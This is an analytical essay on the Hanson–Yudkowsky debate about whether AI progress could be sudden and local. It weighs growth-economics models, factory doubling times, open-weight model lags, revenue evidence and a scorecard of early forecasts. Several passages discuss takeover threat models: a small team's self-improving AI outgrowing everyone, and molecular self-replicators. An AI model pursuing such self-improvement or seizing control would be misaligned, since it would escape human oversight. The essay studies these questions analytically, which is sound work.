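Jones and Tonetti took their rate of automation from a period when engineers had to design a different machine for almost every task. If one AI could learn any job, and robots were good enough to carry out its instructions, thousands of weak links might disappear within a few years. But Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years to develop since a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and driving is only one job. Byrnes and Hanson have the same disagreement over whether intelligence is one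 general ability or many separate skills. Economic history can't settle it, because no general learning machine existed in the past.

### Narrow and broad abilities

AI could also improve itself very quickly without becoming much more useful for other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise the output of the whole economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. For example, a program that gets better at making training runs cheaper will speed up AI progress even if it gets no better at running a hospital.

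Broad abilities will accelerate too only if they keep benefiting from better algorithms. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of further discoveries by 1.2%. This is above 1%, so AI research accelerates. But suppose each gain also makes broad abilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains, perhaps because good data on practical work is running out. The total for broad abilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below 1, so they don't accelerate.

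Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future. They expect the fastest progress in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and slower progress in messier work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the new algorithm for 3-SAT fit this pattern, since a computer could check both results.

The separation might not last. A system that is good only at AI research could discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from very little experience, which would quickly broaden its own abilities. This method would resemble the algorithm Byrnes expects, except that an AI would find it instead of a small team of people.

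### Loops through the economy

Better AI earns money, and the money pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. This can keep progress accelerating even if the software-only loop is too weak alone. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its steps, and the strengths of different loops add up. For example, if the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and the loops through the economy add 0.5, the total of 1.1 is above the 1 needed to sustain acceleration, though neither would be enough alone.

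In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived a general condition for explosive growth by modeling several kinds of research that help one another, as when better chips make software research more productive. Growth explodes if the feedback loops between fields and through the economy are together strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, AI did all software research and 5% of the work in other fields, and growth became infinite within six years.

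The 5% figure is surprising because it suggests that AI wouldn't have to automate most of the economy before growth took off. But the simulation assumes that AI has already automated software research completely. The result holds despite bottlenecks only if automation spreads fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will.

The same loops operate inside individual companies. AI developers' revenue has been tripling about every year, although investors still fund most of the developers' spending. These loops are slower than the software loop because they require making chips and building power stations. They also make it harder for one project to surprise everyone. A company that grows by selling AI needs customers, suppliers and investors, who can all see it growing, and its competitors can buy chips too.

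### How fast could factories double?

A thousandfold rise in output takes ten doublings, so the economy would have to double every ten weeks to achieve it in two years. Even a hundredfold rise would mean doubling about every sixteen weeks. Output includes food, buildings and transport as well as software, so factories, robots and power supplies would have to multiply about as fast as total output.

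If machines did all the work, their number would grow at a rate of sA − d, where s is the share of output that goes into new machines, A is how many machines each one can build in a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year, which the table assumes is 5%.

| Machines that each machine builds in a year | Share of output reinvested | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
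| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 20% | 23 years | 230 years |
| 0.4 | 100% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 4 | 50% | 4 months | 3.5 years |
| 40 | 50% | 13 days | 4 months |

The first row resembles the present economy, in which buildings and equipment are worth about two and a half years of output. If machines produced no more for their cost than they do now, output would take two years to double even if nobody consumed anything. Doubling it within months requires machines that can reproduce themselves about ten times as fast.

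Factories already produce more relative to their value than the economy as a whole, which also has to maintain houses and roads. Hanson's observation that an automated factory can produce goods worth as much as itself in a few months would put A at around 4. But much of the value of those goods comes from parts and materials the factory bought, and a doubling economy would need more factories to make those too.

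80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops together could speed up change in society by 10 or even 100 times, over five to twenty years. If growth of 3% a year sped up that much, the economy would double every two and a half years at the low end and every six months at the high end. Either rate could transform the economy enormously, but neither would produce a thousandfold rise in two years.

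AI chips are the best example of physical equipment that has grown this fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. But chip companies can grow this quickly because they are a small part of the economy and get their electricity, buildings and workers from the rest of it. In the United States, spending on all information-processing equipment is less than 2% of output. If that spending doubled every seven months, it would exceed the country's entire current output in less than three and a half years.

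Construction time matters more the faster an economy grows. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years in putting AI workers to use would lower their growth estimate only slightly. That makes sense for growth of 30% a year, which a one-year delay would reduce to about 24%. But suppose the number of machines could double every month if new ones started work immediately. If each took a year to build and install, the number would double only about every five months.

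Energy would eventually become a limit too. People use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. If energy use rose in step with output, a hundredfold rise would take about 2% of that sunlight and a thousandfold rise about 20%. There is therefore enough sunlight for a hundredfold rise, and perhaps a thousandfold one, but people would have to build the equipment to collect it. Local opposition can slow construction long before sunlight runs short. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects.

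In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids the need for ordinary factories by designing molecular machines that copy themselves. Some bacteria double in less than an hour when food is plentiful, so very fast copying is physically possible. But nobody has built a self-copying molecular machine that can manufacture goods in general, and without one, even an extremely capable AI would have to start with existing factories.

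Trammell and Korinek note, however, that machines could multiply quickly if they could build other machines, even if services such as childcare still needed people. In their example, capital's share of production is a third, so machine growth of 30% a year would raise consumption by only 10% a year. The services that still needed people might therefore do little to stop the growth of a system that mostly built more chips, robots and power stations.

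### Measured effects on productivity

By 2026 the measured effect of AI on output was still small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer employees.

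Economists' forecasts for the whole economy have differed widely, but the cautious ones all fall far short of explosive growth. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points.

Output statistics miss some of AI's benefits. In online experiments, researchers asked how much money people would want for giving up AI chatbots, and the total was far more than AI companies earn from them. Conversable Economist adds that better health could be worth more to people than any rise in output. But neither benefit would show that the economy had become better at producing machines, chips or energy, as very fast growth would require.

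The survey also asked about a period when most firms were using much weaker AI than they can buy now. Executives can report what AI has already done for them, but their forecasts are only guesses about systems they haven't used. Even if the forecasts are right, a 1.4% gain over three years is less than half a percent a year, smaller than the ordinary difference between a good year and a bad one.

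## How the forecasts of 2008 to 2013 have fared

When Yudkowsky posted a list of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions in 2008, Hanson commented that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each one and someone else's forecasts of the same events for comparison. In their own debate, each man's forecasts can be compared with the other's, but they rarely gave probabilities. A rougher test is whose views would have left a believer less surprised by the state of the world in December 2026.

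| Question | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | Closer so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would AI need facts that people enter by hand? | Quite possibly | No | Yudkowsky |
| What would come first? | Emulated brains | AI that programmers write | Yudkowsky |
| Could one system learn many jobs? | Only by combining a vast number of parts | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| How many insights were missing? | Thousands of small ones | About ten | Unclear |
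| How much computing would AI take? | Vast amounts | Perhaps one desktop computer | Hanson |
| Would improvements spread between projects? | Yes, as designs converged | Hardly at all | Hanson |
| Who would lead? | Groups that build on each other's work | One project with the first working prototype | Hanson |

Each man did better on three of the seven questions. Hanson's three matter more for foom, because they concern whether one small project could outgrow everyone else.

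### Cyc and the "really big rock"

Cyc is a database of facts and rules that Lenat's team began entering by hand in 1984. It might record that Bob works as an engineer by linking symbols for "Bob", "works as" and "engineer". A program then draws conclusions from millions of such statements. In December 2008 Hanson praised Cyc's "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge.

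Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of the Moon. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a meaningless symbol to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc could do little more than count and check simple logic. Hanson pointed out that a person couldn't hold a conversation either if every word became a random symbol. His objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't vindicate Cyc, since language models learned far more from ordinary text without Cyc's help.

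Yudkowsky didn't foresee what would replace it, though. A few days later he described telling someone that he was "emphatically not" using neural networks. He also listed ways people convince themselves they can build AI without understanding intelligence, and compared such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". The first was to buy a computer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network on it. Large language models are close to that plan, and nobody fully understands how they work. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that deep learning generalized further and sooner than his earlier arguments implied.

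Hanson's record on this is mixed. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. But he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", which describes training on human text quite well. AlphaGo Zero, which discarded human knowledge of Go, seemed to count against him in 2017, but DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a more complicated game with hidden information, started by imitating human players.

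Yudkowsky was right that an AI good enough for difficult intellectual work could learn many different jobs. He has also said that the success of such simple programs supports his side of the debate, but in his posts he predicted AI's breadth more clearly than its simplicity.

### Brain emulation

Hanson estimated in November 2008 that emulating a human brain would take two to six decades. He accepted most older AI researchers' view that hand-written AI was many decades off, so he guessed that emulation would come first. He called this only a modest disagreement with Yudkowsky.

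His range runs from 2028 to 2068, so the date could still prove right, but he was almost certainly wrong that emulation would come before AI. AI can already do a great deal of human mental work, while emulation remains far away. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and emulating it would take more than a map of its connections.

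The failure matters for foom because Hanson thought emulation was the most likely route to a sudden local jump. The first team to succeed could run thousands of copies if computing was already cheap. He thought the risk was greatest if the last missing piece was a model of how brain cells behave, because one team might find it unexpectedly. If the last piece was an expensive scan, a large consortium would probably pay for it, and everyone would see it coming. AI companies have since built enormous computing capacity, so a late success with emulation could now run on far more hardware than Hanson had reason to expect.

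### About ten insights

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky estimated how many ideas the size of Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect were still missing. After looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science, he guessed "about ten more insights". He ruled out both one and a thousand, and thought a hundred unlikely. A few minutes later he said that one or two might be enough.

The transformer's large share of the measured gains supports Yudkowsky, and the long series of small improvements since then supports Hanson. People who reread the debate after GPT-4 appeared in 2023 disagreed about who had been closer to right. Some cited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had attributed the model's advance over GPT-3 to many small improvements. Others thought most of the advance came from more compute. They added that the first system to reach a new level is often full of awkward fixes that later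 ones don't need, and one of them expected very simple code to match GPT-4 within two or three years.

That prediction came partly true. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, with a combined score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. DeepSeek's network was a variant of the familiar transformer, but its engineers also did a lot of intricate work to get more out of their chips.

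There may turn out to be about ten big ideas, but Yudkowsky expected them to come from understanding intelligence, as Pearl's work did. Researchers instead found most of the important ones by trying things and seeing which networks learned better. That kind of search favors whoever can run more experiments, so a brilliant theorist working alone has less of an advantage.

### A desktop in 2008

Yudkowsky's guess that a 2008 desktop, or even a 1996 one, could run a roughly human-level mind has fared worst as a description of how AI would arrive. He also said at Jane Street that progress wasn't a matter of "throw warm computers at the problem". From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold. Over almost the same period, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell only 44-fold. Chips improved much more slowly than training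 compute grew, so most of the growth came from higher spending, which a small team couldn't have matched.

Hanson's view that cheaper hardware explained most successes in AI fits the period much better. AlexNet combined fairly old ideas with graphics cards that could train a bigger network.

Yudkowsky's defenders point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it. A language model with seven billion weights needs about 14 billion operations to write each fragment of text. A good desktop from 2008 could perform perhaps 20 billion a second, so with enough memory it could write about one fragment a second. But models of that size are much weaker than the best models, and a 2008 desktop would have needed about 30 million years to train GPT-4.

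If the 2017 transformer paper had appeared in 2008, it could have brought language models forward by a decade, but reaching a model like GPT-4 would still have taken much more hardware or many further ideas. The fastest supercomputer of 2008, Roadrunner, performed about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At full speed it could have trained GPT-2 in about a month, but GPT-4 would have taken over 600 years.

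The original guess was about what the best possible program could do, so existing programs can't refute it. Google's researchers trained their first large transformer in three and a half days on eight chips, which shows that an important discovery can begin on modest hardware. By Kaplan's recent figures, most of the latest gains came from better methods, which is closer to Yudkowsky's emphasis, although Kaplan's company still needs enormous computing power to find those methods.

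### Shared designs and private weights

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that if AI projects remained as different from one another as they were then, the improvements they made to themselves would "definitely stay put, not spread". Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in a "dizzying variety of styles" before people settle on one. For example, inventors once built steam-powered cars. Hanson expected commercial AI developers to adopt common standards and share more than academic visionaries did.

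Hanson was right about methods. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, and an improvement to the transformer can also help with images and speech. A company can apply a competitor's idea to its own system without redesigning everything.

Yudkowsky's forecasts were more accurate on learned knowledge. Companies usually train a major new model from scratch, and nobody can extract one model's knowledge of French law from its weights and insert it into a competitor's model. Averaging two networks' weights can combine them, but generally only if the networks shared a starting point and some early training.

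Distillation is an easier way to pass on knowledge. Hobbyists tried it soon after GPT-4 appeared, using GPT-4's output to improve Meta's much smaller LLaMA models. Plain English was good enough for much of this exchange, though Yudkowsky had thought that even AIs with identical code would need a specially designed language to share what they had learned.

The two men also argued about trade secrets. Yudkowsky observed that companies either publish their research or keep it to themselves, and he knew of no group of rivals that traded discoveries only with each other. Hanson answered that any software company in Silicon Valley accepts that its employees will carry secrets to and from competitors. The leading AI companies now publish much less than they did in 2017, so the size of their lead is a better test of Hanson's claim than it was then.

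### How long a lead lasts

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Three months probably understates how far the downloadable models lag, because developers can prepare for public questions or train on them by accident.

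Closed models once had a longer lead. By SemiAnalysis's measure, downloadable models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released it. They caught up with GPT-4o in only seven months. The newsletter Interconnects AI describes downloadable models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do new and more valuable work. A leader can therefore keep earning more than its followers without getting further ahead.

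All of this supports Hanson, but a lead of the same number of months gives a bigger advantage when ability grows faster. A three-month lead makes a model about 1.8 times as capable as its rival if ability grows tenfold a year, but would make it about 8,000 times as capable if ability doubled every week. The gap also excludes unreleased models, such as the one Anthropic used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. And followers who learn from a leader's answers would lose that help if the leader kept its best model private.

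The prediction that a small team could do it has fared worse than the prediction of a short lead. When someone at Jane Street asked whether the team in the basement would release anything before it was ready to take over the world, Yudkowsky joked, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." His institute had been raising money to build a self-improving AI. Some of the companies that now lead did start small, including Anthropic, which began in 2021 with seven founders. But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Newcomers could overtake older firms, but only by using published methods and raising enormous sums.

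### Christiano's revenue test

In 2023 Christiano proposed judging the two views by how much money AI makes before it transforms the economy. If AI's rise is gradual, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time AI can double world output within a year. If it is sudden, he suggested, earnings beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might make, to $10 trillion.

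That range covers six factors of ten. Suppose that, on the sudden view, the jump is equally likely to come in any of them. Christiano expected revenue of about $1 billion in 2023, two factors of ten above the bottom, so a third of the range had passed without a jump. That outcome had a two-thirds chance on the sudden view and was nearly certain on the gradual view, so it favored the gradual view by a factor of 1.5.

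Anthropic's revenue was close to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $68 billion. The quarterly figure was 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kitson's *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026). Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter was $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

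| Annual rate | Share of the range passed | Strength of evidence for a gradual rise | Chance of a gradual rise, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion (Christiano's estimate for 2023) | 33% | 1.5 times | 60% |
| $68 billion (Anthropic alone) | 64% | 2.8 times | 73% |
| $431 billion (Nvidia's data-centre sales) | 77% | 4.4 times | 81% |
| $1 trillion (for comparison) | 83% | 6 times | 86% |

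The two companies' figures shouldn't be added, because AI companies' revenue helps pay for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's sales reflect its customers' spending on AI, which Christiano thought might be a steadier measure than revenue, but they also depend on what those customers hope to earn later. Anthropic's revenue is better evidence that people find AI useful now. Nolan reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, so revenue covered nearly all of its operating costs. Its revenue growth had slowed from about 144% a quarter to 47%, but even at the lower rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year.

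Like Yudkowsky's antiprediction about speed, the test spreads probability evenly over a logarithmic range whose limits are somewhat arbitrary. If the top of Christiano's range were $100 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would favor the gradual view by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.8. The test also cannot favor the sudden view before a jump happens. Christiano accepted this, because someone who expects a jump at an unknown time should become less confident as time passes without one.

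Byrnes objected that his belief in a sudden rise implied nothing about language models' revenue, just as the conservation of energy implies nothing about how fast tritium decays. He noted that translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry, so anyone could have guessed that ordinary AI would earn at least $1 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects language models to level off should say where, and why they could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

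Byrnes is right that the early figures should have surprised nobody. Christiano's question becomes harder to avoid as revenue rises, because a sudden jump can only happen if existing AI hasn't already transformed the world. Anthropic's revenue, at $68 billion, is still less than a thousandth of world output, so such a jump could still happen. The figures are strongest as evidence against a version of foom in which the first useful AI is also the one that takes over.

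### What a score on early forecasts is worth

The results on the seven questions are correlated. Hanson did well on compute, sharing and small teams largely because companies succeeded by training similar networks on huge numbers of chips. If a method that needs less compute, such as the one Byrnes expects, replaced this approach, all three results could reverse. The same success accounts for most of Yudkowsky's good results, since networks that learn from text made Cyc unnecessary, arrived before emulation and turned out to be general.

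Hanson's rule of relying on concepts that have worked before also gets some support. Economic ideas about standards and competition led him to expect designs to converge and improvements to spread, while Yudkowsky's reasoning from evolution led him to underestimate compute. But growth economics gave Hanson no way to judge whether a single algorithm could learn law, programming and French, and he mostly guessed wrong.

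Even learning whether foom happens might reveal little about which man forecast better. Hanson put the chance at about 1% and attributed a figure of about 10% to Yudkowsky. Based on those figures, if foom never happens, the result will favor Hanson by a factor of only 1.1 (99% against 90%). If it does happen, the result will favor Yudkowsky by a factor of ten.

One of Yudkowsky's forecasts may soon be easier to check. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he predicted that programmers would not be able to improve an AI smoothly to the level of a very smart human, and then somewhat beyond, without it coming to understand its own workings well enough to set off an intelligence explosion. AI has now surpassed nearly all people in parts of mathematics without an explosion, but it still fails at some ordinary research work, such as complex debugging. If it overtakes people at that work too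 and progress remains smooth, Yudkowsky will have been wrong about something much more central to his theory than anything he wrote about Cyc or desktop computers.
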